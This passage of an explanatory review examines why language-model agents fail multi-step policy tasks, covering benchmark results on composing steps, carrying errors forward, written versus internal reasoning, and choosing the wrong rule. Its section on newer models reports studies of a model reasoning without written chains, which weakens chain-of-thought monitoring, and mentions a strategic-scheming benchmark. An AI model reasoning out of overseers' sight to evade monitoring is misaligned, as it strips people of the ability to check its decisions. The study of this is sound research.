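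The gap has since shrunk but not vanished. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested models on questions such as the birth year of a book's author. A model might correctly answer that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and that Boyne was born in 1971, yet give the wrong year when asked when the book's author was born. On four kinds of question, with 100 examples of each, GPT-4o failed 49% of the combined questions whose individual steps it could do, while o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, failed 18%. Reasoning helped DeepSeek's models less. DeepSeek-V3 failed 41% of such questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 failed 31%.

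The gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model, with one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), to 39% in the largest, with 405 billion. But it did not shrink between 70 billion and 405 billion.

### AgentCoMa: choosing, then calculating

The questions in *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2026) are closer to the work of an agent with a policy. Each combines one everyday judgement with one arithmetic operation. In one question, someone is cleaning a kitchen with a tiled floor, 3.5 m by 4 m, and a carpeted bedroom, 4.5 m by 5 m, and the model must calculate how many square metres they mop if they mop wherever possible. The model has to exclude the bedroom, because carpets aren't mopped, and then multiply 3.5 by 4.

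Each of the 180 test questions has two simpler versions. One asks only for the judgement (which floor can be mopped?), and the other gives the judgement and asks only for the arithmetic. The models wrote out their reasoning in every version. Across 61 models, median accuracy was above 85% on each step alone. Models got both steps right separately on a median of nearly 75% of questions, but median accuracy on the full questions, which require both steps, was 42%.

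The table shows some of the 16 models that Alazraki and colleagues examined more closely, with the human results. All figures are percentages.

| Who answered | Judgement alone | Arithmetic alone | Both right separately | Combined question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1 | 83.9 | 68.3 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 94.4 | 95.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 |
| SimpleRL 32B | 95.6 | 97.8 | 93.9 | 66.7 |
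| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9 | 96.1 | 90.0 | 73.3 |
| Average of 16 models | 88 | 90 | 80 | 51 |
| Non-expert people | 84.4 | 89.4 | 78.9 | 82.8 |

Models fail combined questions more often than their error rates on the separate steps would imply. Llama 3.3 70B got both steps right separately on 90% of questions, which matches the product of its accuracies on the two steps, but it answered only 73% of the combined questions correctly. Models trained to reason, such as SimpleRL 32B, had gaps as large as those of the other models.

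The 45 people in the comparison worked without calculators or web search and showed no such loss. They did slightly better on the combined questions than on both steps separately, possibly because different people answered different versions of each question.

Alazraki and colleagues report an average gap of 29 percentage points, whereas Khandelwal and Pavlick report the share of questions a model fails among those whose steps it can do, so the two figures are not directly comparable. In AgentCoMa, when models with at least 14 billion parameters failed the combined question, they could do both steps separately 83% of the time. This implies that they failed roughly 36% of the combined questions whose steps they could do.

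The same 16 models lost almost no accuracy when combining two steps of the same kind. On Bamboogle, which joins two factual questions, they got both steps right separately 53% of the time and the combined question right 52% of the time. On MultiArith, which joins two sums, the difference was under one point, but scores were so close to perfect that there was little room for a gap, so Bamboogle is the more informative comparison. In over 80% of Bamboogle failures, the model also failed at least one of the separate steps, while in about three-quarters of AgentCoMa failures it could do both.

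An agent applying a policy must similarly decide what a clause covers, then calculate with the items it covers. One of the models' mistakes shows how these two steps can interfere. A fitness app awards a medal for each event with at least 20 active athletes. Asked which events qualify, Llama 3.3 70B correctly left out basketball, because two teams of five make only ten players. Asked to count the medals, it reasoned that a basketball session might contain several matches, counted all four games, and answered seven instead of three. Its arithmetic was right, but it had relaxed the condition for which events to count.

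AgentCoMa only partly resembles the task of applying a policy. Its questions depend on unwritten knowledge, whereas a good policy states what qualifies. They also involve no tools or search.

The results for commercial models suggest a smaller gap. GPT-4o scored 72% on the judgement, 76% on the arithmetic and 68% on the combination, which is higher than the product of the two step scores, 55%. o3-mini scored 72% on the combination, compared with a product of 77%. Both results come from a preliminary set of 60 questions, so each score could easily be off by ten points. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed a clear gap, scoring 92% and 94% on the steps but 71% on the combination. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so AgentCoMa does not establish how large the gap is in the best current models.

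### What might cause the gap

Alazraki and colleagues tested several explanations, including that the combined questions are harder because they contain more text than the judgement questions. When they added the unused numbers to the judgement questions, average accuracy across the 16 models fell from 88% to 81%. If arithmetic accuracy stayed at 90%, the product of the two accuracies would be about 73%, still far above the 51% that the models achieved on the combined questions. Extra text therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

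They also measured how predictable the wording was to each model, as a sign of how closely it resembled the training data. The combined questions were less predictable than either step alone. This is consistent with models having rarely seen such combinations in training, but it does not prove that this rarity causes the errors.

Two further tests examined the models' internal activity. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of attention on the question rather than on the model's reply so far was 70.8% for combined questions, 71.5% for judgements and 72.2% for arithmetic. The differences are statistically significant but very small. The second test identified the neurons that contribute most to the correct answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons for combined questions overlapped by 39% with those for arithmetic and by 3% with those for judgements. In GeneralReasoner 4B, the overlaps were 54% and 10%.

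Alazraki and colleagues conclude that the models treat a combined question as if it were only arithmetic. The neuron test is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a combined question has the same numerical answer as its arithmetic version and much of the same wording, while the judgement version has a different answer, usually a list. Some of the difference in neuron overlap might therefore appear even in a model that handled both steps well.

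Prompting models to break up the question by asking themselves follow-up questions and answering them in turn reduced the average gap only slightly, from 29 points to 27.

Splitting the work into separate calls has a much larger effect on simpler tasks. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tested chains of one-line functions, each of which adds a number to the previous result. Models got 88% to 100% right with one function. With eight functions in a single call, the Qwen, Phi and Mistral models got only 1% to 15% right, far below the 36% or more expected if they handled each function as accurately as they handled one alone. When each call handled one function and received the previous result, the same models got 43% to 99% right. That is about what their single-function accuracy predicts, because each call resembled the single step on which they did well.

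### What an early mistake does to later steps

An early error can make the final result wrong in two ways. The agent may carry out every later step correctly but on a wrong value, as when the clinic's agent miscalculates a patient's BMI as 23.8, compares it correctly with the threshold and refuses the patient. Or errors already in the conversation may make the model more likely to get later steps wrong.

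Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, measured how well small open models make each call separately from how their earlier mistakes affect later calls. Each tool returned a number, and whether that number was odd or even determined which tool to call next. In tasks with six calls, Llama 3.1 8B made 57% of its calls correctly when the researchers supplied a correct history, but only 18% when it continued from its own earlier calls.

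Most of this loss came from wrong values carried over from earlier calls. The usual scoring compares each call with a fixed reference solution. Once a model has made an error, it can match that reference only by luck, because it is not given the formulas that generate the right numbers. None of the 869 calls after an error counted as correct. Noorain and colleagues then rescored the calls by whether each one followed correctly from the value the model held. By that measure, an earlier error reduced accuracy by about 15% in Llama 3.1 8B and 32% in another small model, ALLaM 2 7B. Both estimates are very uncertain, and a stronger model, Qwen3.6 27B, made no errors in 298 calls. The study also shows that a test with a fixed reference can fail to detect an agent's recovery.

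Sinha and colleagues studied the second effect, a decline in the model's own work, over much longer tasks. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the model received one or more words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge and didn't have to plan what to look up, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

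All but the two smallest of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main experiment were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when the best model, Qwen3-32B, answered without reasoning, more than half of its runs contained a mistake within 15 turns. If it had stayed 99% accurate on every turn, it would have taken about 69 turns for half of its runs to contain a mistake. The models were also nearly perfect when they only had to look up values or only had to add them. Their accuracy fell because they had to keep a running total while doing both.

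To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial histories that contained a chosen share of errors. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an update as correct if it followed from the previous total, even when that total was wrong. The smaller models did worse than at the start even with an error-free history, which suggests that the length of the conversation lowered their accuracy. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell. Very large models that answered without reasoning, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed accurate after a long error-free history but still did worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow errors with more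 errors.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or working out each turn afresh may have helped. Their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Without it, even the largest models could handle no more than six words at 80% accuracy. With it, the limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every step had to be right, GPT-5's result would require about 99.99% accuracy per step.

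The number of steps in a task is, by itself, a poor guide to whether a model will complete it. GPT-5 could add over 2,000 numbers when it was given the plan and every step was alike. But it solved under 30% of the deeper FuncBenchGen tasks, which needed only ten functions, because there it had to work out the plan itself. An agent reading a policy usually has to work out the plan too.

Self-conditioning may also affect agents on more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld involved something similar, such as an agent repeating the same unhelpful search. These estimates are rough because it is often debatable which step was wrong. Under strict grading, one uncorrected error may fail the trial, and further errors then do not lower the score. They still matter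 because they can expose a customer to several wrong actions instead of one and make the agent less likely to recover.

### When checking makes a chain more reliable

An agent that finds and repairs its errors can complete a task more often than the product of its unaided per-step accuracies. Suppose a check flags a wrong result with probability c and a correct one with probability f, and the agent redoes each flagged step once with its original accuracy p. Its accuracy per step then changes from p to p + p(1 − p)(c − f). If p is 95%, a check that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct results raises accuracy per step to 98.6%, and the success rate over 20 steps from 36% to 75%.

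The formula also shows that checking is useless if the check flags correct and wrong results equally often, because c − f is then zero. The calculation assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first. An agent that misread a clause may misread it the same way again, and then even a perfect check brings no gain.

In the addition test, Sinha and colleagues told models to check the previous total before each new turn and recalculate it if necessary. This helped Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models with reasoning gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Taking a majority vote among several answers from Gemma3 12B helped only slightly.

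Removing old turns from the conversation worked better because it left fewer of the model's past mistakes in the context. But this method suits a running total, where the model can work from the latest value alone. The clinic's agent would have to keep the admission clause and the patient's measurements, however old they were.

Errors also differ in how easily an agent can notice them. A malformed tool call usually returns an error message, which gives the agent a reason to try again, but a valid call with a wrong value runs without an error. If the clinic's agent enrols a patient because of a miscalculated BMI, the enrolment tool reports success, and nothing in that reply prompts the agent to recheck the calculation.

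## How does a model carry an intermediate result, and does written reasoning help?

A model can carry an intermediate result in its internal activity while it produces the next piece of text, or it can write the result down and read it back. Writing it down is more reliable for most models, although the strongest models of late 2026 can complete some ten-step chains without writing anything down. Written reasoning has helped agents a great deal when they had to combine facts from different points in a run, but much less when facts were missing or the model misjudged what applied.

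### Layers and forward passes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which write one token at a time. Each new token takes one forward pass, which is a single run through a fixed stack of layers, often several dozen. At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token in the text so far. The layer updates these lists first through attention, which brings in information from the lists of earlier tokens, and then through a feed-forward network, which transforms each list separately.

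Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so layer 10 can't use anything layer 29 produces. Suppose a model with 60 layers must answer in one pass whether the clinic's patient qualifies. It has to work out her BMI before it can compare it with the thresholds. If the BMI is ready by layer 25, 35 layers remain for the comparison, but if it isn't ready until layer 55, the last five may not be enough. The model also can't use a value to recall a fact if the value appears only after the layers that recall that fact.

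The number of layers limits how many calculations can follow one another in a single pass, even though later tokens can attend to earlier ones. A value that first appears in layer 55 at one token is available to later tokens only from layer 56 upwards. A longer prompt lets the model do more calculations in parallel, but it does not raise this limit.

Writing the value down removes the limit. Once the model has written "BMI = 27.7", those tokens enter the next pass at the first layer, so all 60 layers can use the value, whether or not it is correct, in that pass and every later one, as long as the text stays in the context window. This is how chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, can help with steps that depend on earlier results.

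Agents get some intermediate results in writing even when they don't write out their reasoning. A search puts the admission clause into the conversation, and a calculator returns the BMI as text. The model then only has to use that text to choose the next call in a single pass. Tests that require an answer in one pass therefore apply to one decision in an agent's run, and the agent may complete many more steps over the whole run.

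### What the theory proves

The main theoretical results concern function composition, which means using the result of one lookup as the input to another. Suppose one table lists each employee's manager and a second lists each person's office. To find the office of Ana's manager, a model must compose the two tables. The domain size, n, is the number of people in each table.

Peng and colleagues (2024) proved a limit for a single attention layer. According to Basu's summary of the theorem, no such layer can do this task reliably if the tables are so large that

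H(d + 1)p < n log n.

Here H is the number of heads (attention operations that run in parallel), d is the length of the list of numbers for each token, and p is the number of bits in each of those numbers. The left side reflects how much information the heads can pass on, and the right side is roughly the number of bits needed to record a table with n entries. With H = 32, d = 128 and p = 16, the left side is 66,048, so the theorem applies to tables of more than about 5,300 entries. For smaller tables, the theorem does not show whether the layer can do the task.

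A second theorem by Peng and colleagues shows that for iterated composition, where lookups follow one another, the number of written steps must grow at least in proportion to √(n/(Hdp)). For the example layer, ignoring the constant factor, this bound reaches ten steps only when the table has about 6.6 million entries.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) proved that a transformer can solve a wider class of problems if it can write intermediate tokens, and that the class grows with the number of tokens allowed. Part of the reason is that an idealised transformer answering in one pass can compute no more than a circuit of constant depth, however long its input (Merrill et al., 2022). Each written token adds another pass, so the depth of the whole calculation can grow with the problem.

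These results don't establish how a deployed model will handle a three-step policy question. The theorem on composition covers one layer, while a deployed model has dozens and could do the first lookup in one layer and the second in another. Basu also notes this limit and uses the theorems only to motivate rough predictions. The result on written steps concerns problems that become more demanding as the input gets longer. A three-step question has a fixed number of steps, and dozens of layers may well be enough to carry them out.

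Both kinds of theorem also concern what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, so they do not show whether training has produced those weights in a particular model. Even when written steps can provably solve a problem, a model may not write the right ones.

Dziri and colleagues (2023) tested transformers on multiplication of long numbers, logic puzzles and dynamic programming, a method that builds a solution from the solutions to smaller problems. Accuracy collapsed as the problems got deeper. They concluded that the models were matching patterns from training instead of composing steps. Training the models on step-by-step solutions did not help them with problems unlike those they had trained on. These results predate models trained to reason at length, such as GPT-5, so the depths at which accuracy collapsed are out of date.

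### Two-step questions answered at once

Researchers test a model's latent reasoning, meaning what it can work out internally, by making it answer immediately. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* gives the example of asking which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The model has to find the 86 and use it without writing it down.

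A model can give the right answer without working out the intermediate result. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the Games. But "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" may appear together so often in the training data that the model gives the right country without working out the year. It could also guess a country that is often correct. To rule out the first shortcut, the researchers excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

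*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, which they could not have seen linked to the answer anywhere else. The models failed to combine two invented facts even when they knew both, but they could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real.

Other work looked for where in the model the chain breaks. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), Biran and colleagues (2024) and others showed that a model often retrieves the intermediate result correctly but then fails to use it in its higher layers. This would be expected if the result appears too late in the sequence of layers. However, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models work through successive steps in successive layers, so the explanation is not settled.

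In these experiments the models had to recall facts from training, whereas an agent usually has the policy and the customer's details in its context. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested a simpler case in which the prompt contained all the facts needed. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, said that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. The model had to find the matching person in the first group and copy that person's birth year. Guessing among the three years would be correct 33.3% of the time.

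Models with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, could barely do it. The transformers among them scored about 50%, as they would if they worked out the answer to a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage over guessing. Changing the wording or answer format made little difference. A company's policy is often many times longer than 500 tokens, so a small model that must act without writing anything could struggle to connect even two clauses.

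### Newer models do more in one pass

The largest commercial models do much better. On a new set of questions about facts that models already know, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* found that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions without written reasoning. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%, and did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

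GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, did much better in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports tests on 37 benchmarks in which the model was told to begin its reply with the final answer. The tester confirmed that it produced no hidden reasoning tokens. On a benchmark of lookup chains up to ten steps long, Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly, while the earlier GPT-5.5 answered 63% correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the benchmarks.

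| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Logic-grid puzzles | 3 | 35 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3 | 15 |

Some of the improvement may come from the prompt, because Astra's instructions differed from GPT-5.5's and were better at getting the model to answer immediately. The low scores on Sudoku and KenKen show that a limit remains. Solving these puzzles often requires trying a number, following its consequences and undoing it, which is hard to do in a single pass.

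A further trial shows that extra tokens can help even if they contain no reasoning. When the tester added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 points. One explanation is that the model used the extra tokens to do more calculations in parallel. But on a benchmark of strategic scheming with numerical answers, adding just ten numbers lowered the score by about 14 points.

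The post also estimates that Astra's time horizon without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with three minutes for GPT-5.5. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate is rough because Astra got almost everything right on ten benchmarks, and the set of benchmarks had too few long tasks to find its limit. The real results alone gave a median estimate of 7.2 hours, with no upper bound. To get a more plausible figure, the tester added ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them.

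The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar jump in mathematics. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems without writing out its working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models tested earlier was about six minutes. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are.

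Better general training seems to account for part of the improvement. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, also reason better without a chain of thought. They also found that some architectural changes help.

One such change, looping, would directly address the problem of values that arrive too late. A looped transformer sends its internal results through the same layers again before it writes a token, so a value that appears late in the first loop is available to the early layers in the second. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) notes reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. If the reports are right, Astra can do more dependent steps per token than its number of layers suggests.

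The eight-billion-parameter models' failure on one simple link is therefore compatible with Astra's success on ten. The models differ in size, training and perhaps architecture, and the comparison can't show which difference matters most. Stronger latent reasoning also makes an agent's errors harder to trace. If an agent refuses the clinic's patient without writing down a BMI, a reader of its log can't tell whether it miscalculated the BMI or misread the clause.

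### Fresh reasoning and old notes

When an agent writes out its reasoning at every turn, the new reasoning may help with the current decision, and the earlier reasoning may serve as notes. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, separated these effects in a small task in which an agent must follow a rule while the facts change.

The agent manages three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. It must move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked one, and leave the report locked at the end. The first message lists the state of every lock. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switches the lock on a random file and announces which file, but not whether it is now locked. The agent must infer this from the announcement and the earlier state, or use a turn to check. The prompt always contains the full history of events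 and commands, so the agent has the information it needs.

Mouseli and Moayedi turned reasoning on or off and varied how much of its earlier text the agent could see. They defined the violation rate as the percentage of attempts to move or delete a file still in the log folder that targeted a locked file. The table gives this rate for two small open models.

| Reasoning before each command | Earlier text kept | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
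|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands only | 22.8 | 15.2 | 28.5 |
| Yes | Commands only | 1.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Yes | Replies without the reasoning | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Yes | Replies and reasoning | 1.4 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

Fresh reasoning accounted for most of the reduction, lowering Qwen3-8B's violation rate by 20.9 percentage points even when the agent could not see any of its earlier reasoning. The agent's rate of complete success also rose from 44% to 76%, so it did not reduce violations by avoiding the task.

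Reasoning reduced violations in all five sizes of Qwen3 that Mouseli and Moayedi tested. The reduction was 26.4 points in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), 11.5 points in the largest (14 billion), and between 15.7 and 20.5 points in the other three. The figure for the smallest model is very uncertain because that model seldom tried to move a file.

Keeping the old reasoning as well lowered violations only slightly in the short episodes, by 0.5 points in Qwen3-8B, which could be chance, and by 1.4 points in Qwen3.5-9B. Mouseli and Moayedi did not test this in the other sizes. Keeping the old reasoning also raised Qwen3.5-9B's rate of complete success from 53% to 65%, and the model more often left the report locked. In episodes of 16 turns, it reduced Qwen3-8B's violations by a further 2.8 points.

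Notes can also mislead an agent after a later event makes them wrong. Mouseli and Moayedi took 75 points at which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then added an event that locked it. Without fresh reasoning, the agent moved the locked file in 31 cases when it could see its notes and in only 10 when it could not.

Fresh reasoning reduced the 31 errors to 21. In all 21, the lock had switched at least once before, and the agent reasoned that the file was unlocked. It may have confused the new announcement with an earlier one. When the researchers labelled each announcement with its place in the sequence, errors in a rerun fell from 26 to 13.

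The same problem could arise at the clinic. Suppose the agent notes that a patient is ineligible because her BMI is 26, and a later message gives a newer weight. The original note remains in the conversation and looks like a finished conclusion. The agent has to notice that the new weight affects this conclusion and recalculate her BMI.

### What the written reasoning contributes

Chain of thought might help simply because more tokens allow more calculation. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved decisions and changed the text just before the command. Qwen3-8B violated a lock in 49% of attempts with no reasoning, 6% with its own reasoning, and 47% when the reasoning was replaced with an equal number of dots. Each rate rests on only 43 to 58 attempts, but the gap between 6% and the other two is large. Filler helped GPT-6 Astra with mathematics, but it made little difference for this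 much smaller model, which had to keep track of locks.

Even when the researchers gave the model an accurate table of every file's lock and location immediately before it chose a command, violations fell only to 32% of attempts. These violations remained because the model often moved files that the table listed as locked. Its own reasoning also seems to have helped it connect a file's state with what the rule allowed. A tool that computes the right value for an agent may therefore fix the calculation without stopping the agent from misapplying its policy.

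The model's actions followed its written reasoning closely, even when the reasoning was wrong. In another test, the researchers prepared 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file. When they gave it the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of the 114 pairs. The history still contained the correct value, but that value hardly affected the choice.

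Mouseli and Moayedi tested small models from a single developer in an artificial setting. A model that can follow ten lookups in one pass may be able to track a few locks without writing anything down. Old notes might also matter more in a long customer-service conversation if the system has shortened or removed the original messages.

In research on more varied tasks, earlier reasoning matters more. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, took successful runs by Qwen3.5-9B on simulated science experiments and web shopping. They deleted all the reasoning after a chosen turn and had the model choose its next actions again. Some earlier reasoning supported only the next action, while some was enough for the model to choose the same actions over several further turns.

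They then trained the model to reason only when its earlier reasoning no longer sufficed. Compared with ordinary training, this reduced reasoning tokens by 32% on the science tasks and by 80% on web shopping, with comparable success rates. The reductions were 46% on a benchmark for using apps and 62% on one for searching for information.

This is compatible with the results on file locks. A shopper's requirements usually stay the same from page to page, so a plan made at the start remains useful, but a note about a lock becomes wrong as soon as the lock switches. Cheng and colleagues also trained their model to decide when to reason, while Mouseli and Moayedi used models without further training. Together, the two studies suggest that an agent most needs to reason again after something it relied on has changed. For an agent applying a policy, one such moment would be when a lookup returns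 an unexpected value.

### Diagnosing and repairing faults

Agents also need to combine different kinds of work. *Compositional Investigation* (C and Yashwanth) tested this with five faults in software with several services. The agent had to gather evidence, connect events across services, find the faulty code and change it. A program then graded the fix by trying to reproduce the fault, so the grade did not depend on a language model's output.

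Three models with reasoning each repaired all five faults, and three without it each repaired only one. One model in the comparison, grok-4-1-fast, ran both ways and repaired five with reasoning and one without, so differences between models cannot explain its result.

With only five faults, an agent that succeeds 55% of the time would still repair all of them in one trial in 20. Grok-4-1-fast succeeded in all five runs with reasoning and one of the five without. If reasoning made no difference and the six successes fell at random among the ten runs, all five runs with reasoning would succeed in one case out of 42. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but five faults are too few to estimate how large the benefit would be on others.

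Most of the failures without reasoning were runs that never finished. C and Yashwanth interpret this as a failure to settle on intermediate conclusions and move on to the next stage. For example, an agent might keep reading logs after it has enough evidence to name the faulty service. If it wrote "the fault is in the payment service", later turns could start from that conclusion. The scores alone don't show whether this explanation is right, because reasoning might equally have helped the agents understand the code.

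### When more reasoning does not help

Written reasoning helped little or not at all in other tests. In Basu's health-record study, performance declined as the number of steps grew, and extended thinking did not significantly reduce that decline. Greater reasoning effort brought uneven gains on the HANDBOOK.md benchmark. The gap in AgentCoMa appeared even though the models wrote out their reasoning.

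The tasks differ in whether the model has the facts it needs. In the file-lock task, the history always contains enough to work out each lock, and in fault repair the agent can look for evidence. In the health-record study, the shortened records may have left out some facts, such as a patient's height, that the model could not recover by reasoning.

In AgentCoMa, the facts were available, and the difficulty was deciding which were relevant. In the fitness-app question, the model got this decision wrong in its written reasoning. Writing down an intermediate result preserves it for later steps, but the model must first get it right. The same problem occurred when Mouseli and Moayedi gave an agent reasoning written for a different history.

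The benefit of written reasoning also depends on how much a model can do in one pass. Qwen3-8B broke the lock rule in more than a fifth of its attempts without reasoning, so reasoning had a lot of room to help. GPT-6 Astra answers every ten-step lookup correctly without writing anything, so a chain of thought cannot improve its accuracy on that task. Its scores on logic-grid puzzles and Sudoku leave much more room for improvement. A result from one model on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence about whether reasoning will help with another model or task.

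## Why do agents choose the wrong rule?

An agent can choose the wrong rule in four ways. It may never retrieve the document that contains the right one. It may mistake a similar rule for the right one. It may find the main rule but miss an exception or prerequisite. Or it may use a rule it remembers from training, or one that has expired, instead of the rule in force.

A better search tool would directly fix only the failure to retrieve a document. The other errors can happen even when the right text is already in the context window. In RuleTrek, GPT-6.1-Sol's most common first error was choosing the wrong rules, and the right text was usually in its context window when it did.

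### RuleArena: every rule in the prompt

*RULEARENA* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first tests that required models both to choose among real rules and to calculate with them. In its 816 problems, models work out the cost of an American Airlines ticket with checked bags (10 rules), decide whether trades and signings obey the rules of the NBA, the main US basketball league (54 rules), or compute a household's income tax (31 rules). Each prompt contains all the rules for its domain, up to 20,000 tokens, so models don't have to retrieve rules, though they can still overlook them.

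GPT-4o read each answer and recorded which rules the model had used. From these records, Zhou and colleagues calculated three measures alongside the share of correct answers:

- Recall is the share of the rules a problem needs that the model applied.
- Precision is the share of the rules the model applied that the problem needs.
- Application correctness is the share of the applied rules that the model carried out correctly.

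Suppose a problem needs ten rules. A model applies nine of them and one irrelevant rule, and makes an arithmetic mistake in one of the ten it applied. Its recall, precision and computation accuracy are all 90%, but its final answer is almost certainly wrong.

The table gives the results, in percent, for o1-preview, the strongest model overall, when it had no worked example to follow.

| Domain | Difficulty | Recall | Precision | Application correctness | Correct answers |
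|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage | Easiest | 88.8 | 100 | 96.8 | 54 |
| Baggage | Hardest | 85.5 | 100 | 95.8 | 21 |
| Basketball | Easiest | 50.2 | 74.2 | Not measured | 44 |
| Basketball | Hardest | 41.5 | 74.7 | Not measured | 24 |
| Tax | Easiest | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 72 |
| Tax | Hardest | 97.6 | 100 | 91.4 | 19 |

The other models did much worse on baggage and tax. GPT-4o solved 2% of the easiest baggage problems and none of the hardest problems in either domain. When given a worked example, it solved 32% of the easiest baggage problems, mainly because it overlooked fewer rules.

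The perfect precision on baggage and tax may partly reflect the method. In those domains, GPT-4o filled in a template of the correct calculation, which left little room to record an irrelevant rule. Recall on basketball may be low partly because human annotators listed every rule that a thorough person would consider, and a model can correctly approve a legal trade without mentioning them all.

### Similar rules

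Basketball was the only domain in which models often applied unnecessary rules. Many of its rules are similar to others that cover the same situation under different conditions.

In one documented case, a team had a payroll of $140 million, just below the league's salary cap. Teams below the cap may use one version of the "mid-level exception" to sign a player for up to about $8.0 million in the first year. The model had both versions of the rule in its prompt but used the one for teams above the cap, which allows about $12.8 million. It could therefore have approved a $10 million salary that the rules forbid.

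Zhou and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant rules reduce accuracy. They added tax forms containing only zeros to the easiest tax problems, which left the correct answers unchanged. Accuracy fell substantially for every model. Adding the same amount of meaningless text instead made little difference, so the models were distracted mainly by the extra rules, not the extra length.

Reminding a model of a rule does not ensure that the model will use it in the right problems. On the harder basketball problems, a worked example raised recall but generally lowered the share of correct answers. Without the example, models never applied one of its rules, on how free agents count against the salary cap. With the example, they applied the rule in 23% of the problems that needed it, but 80% of their uses were in problems that didn't.

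### What calculation adds

A model can choose every rule correctly and still get the wrong answer by miscalculating. In one tax problem, a model chose the right worksheet and rate, then multiplied $146,144 by 0.24 and got $35,094.56 instead of $35,074.56. Most of the rules that models carried out least accurately, such as adding up all of a passenger's fees, combine two or more earlier results.

Letting the models write Python code for the calculation helped. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32% to 44% on the easiest baggage problems and from 16% to 33% on the middle group, but it still failed most problems in both groups. Python correctly computes whatever formula the model writes, even if the formula leaves out a rule.

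All six models are from 2024, so these success rates are out of date. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 86% on RuleTrek's tax tasks, which suggests that current models handle such calculations much better, although the problems were different. The confusion over rules is more likely to have lasted, since it also appears in 2026 tests of newer models.

### Missed exceptions and prerequisites

In one of RuleArena's baggage cases, a bag weighs 98 pounds and measures 64 inches in total. The overweight fee is $200 and the oversize fee is $30, but the airline charges only the higher of the two. The model added them and got $230.

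Most of the rules that models overlooked in RuleArena apply only in certain circumstances. A fee for every bag is hard to miss because every calculation needs it. To apply a rule for bags that are both too heavy and too large, a model must detect that both conditions hold and recall that the policy treats this case differently.
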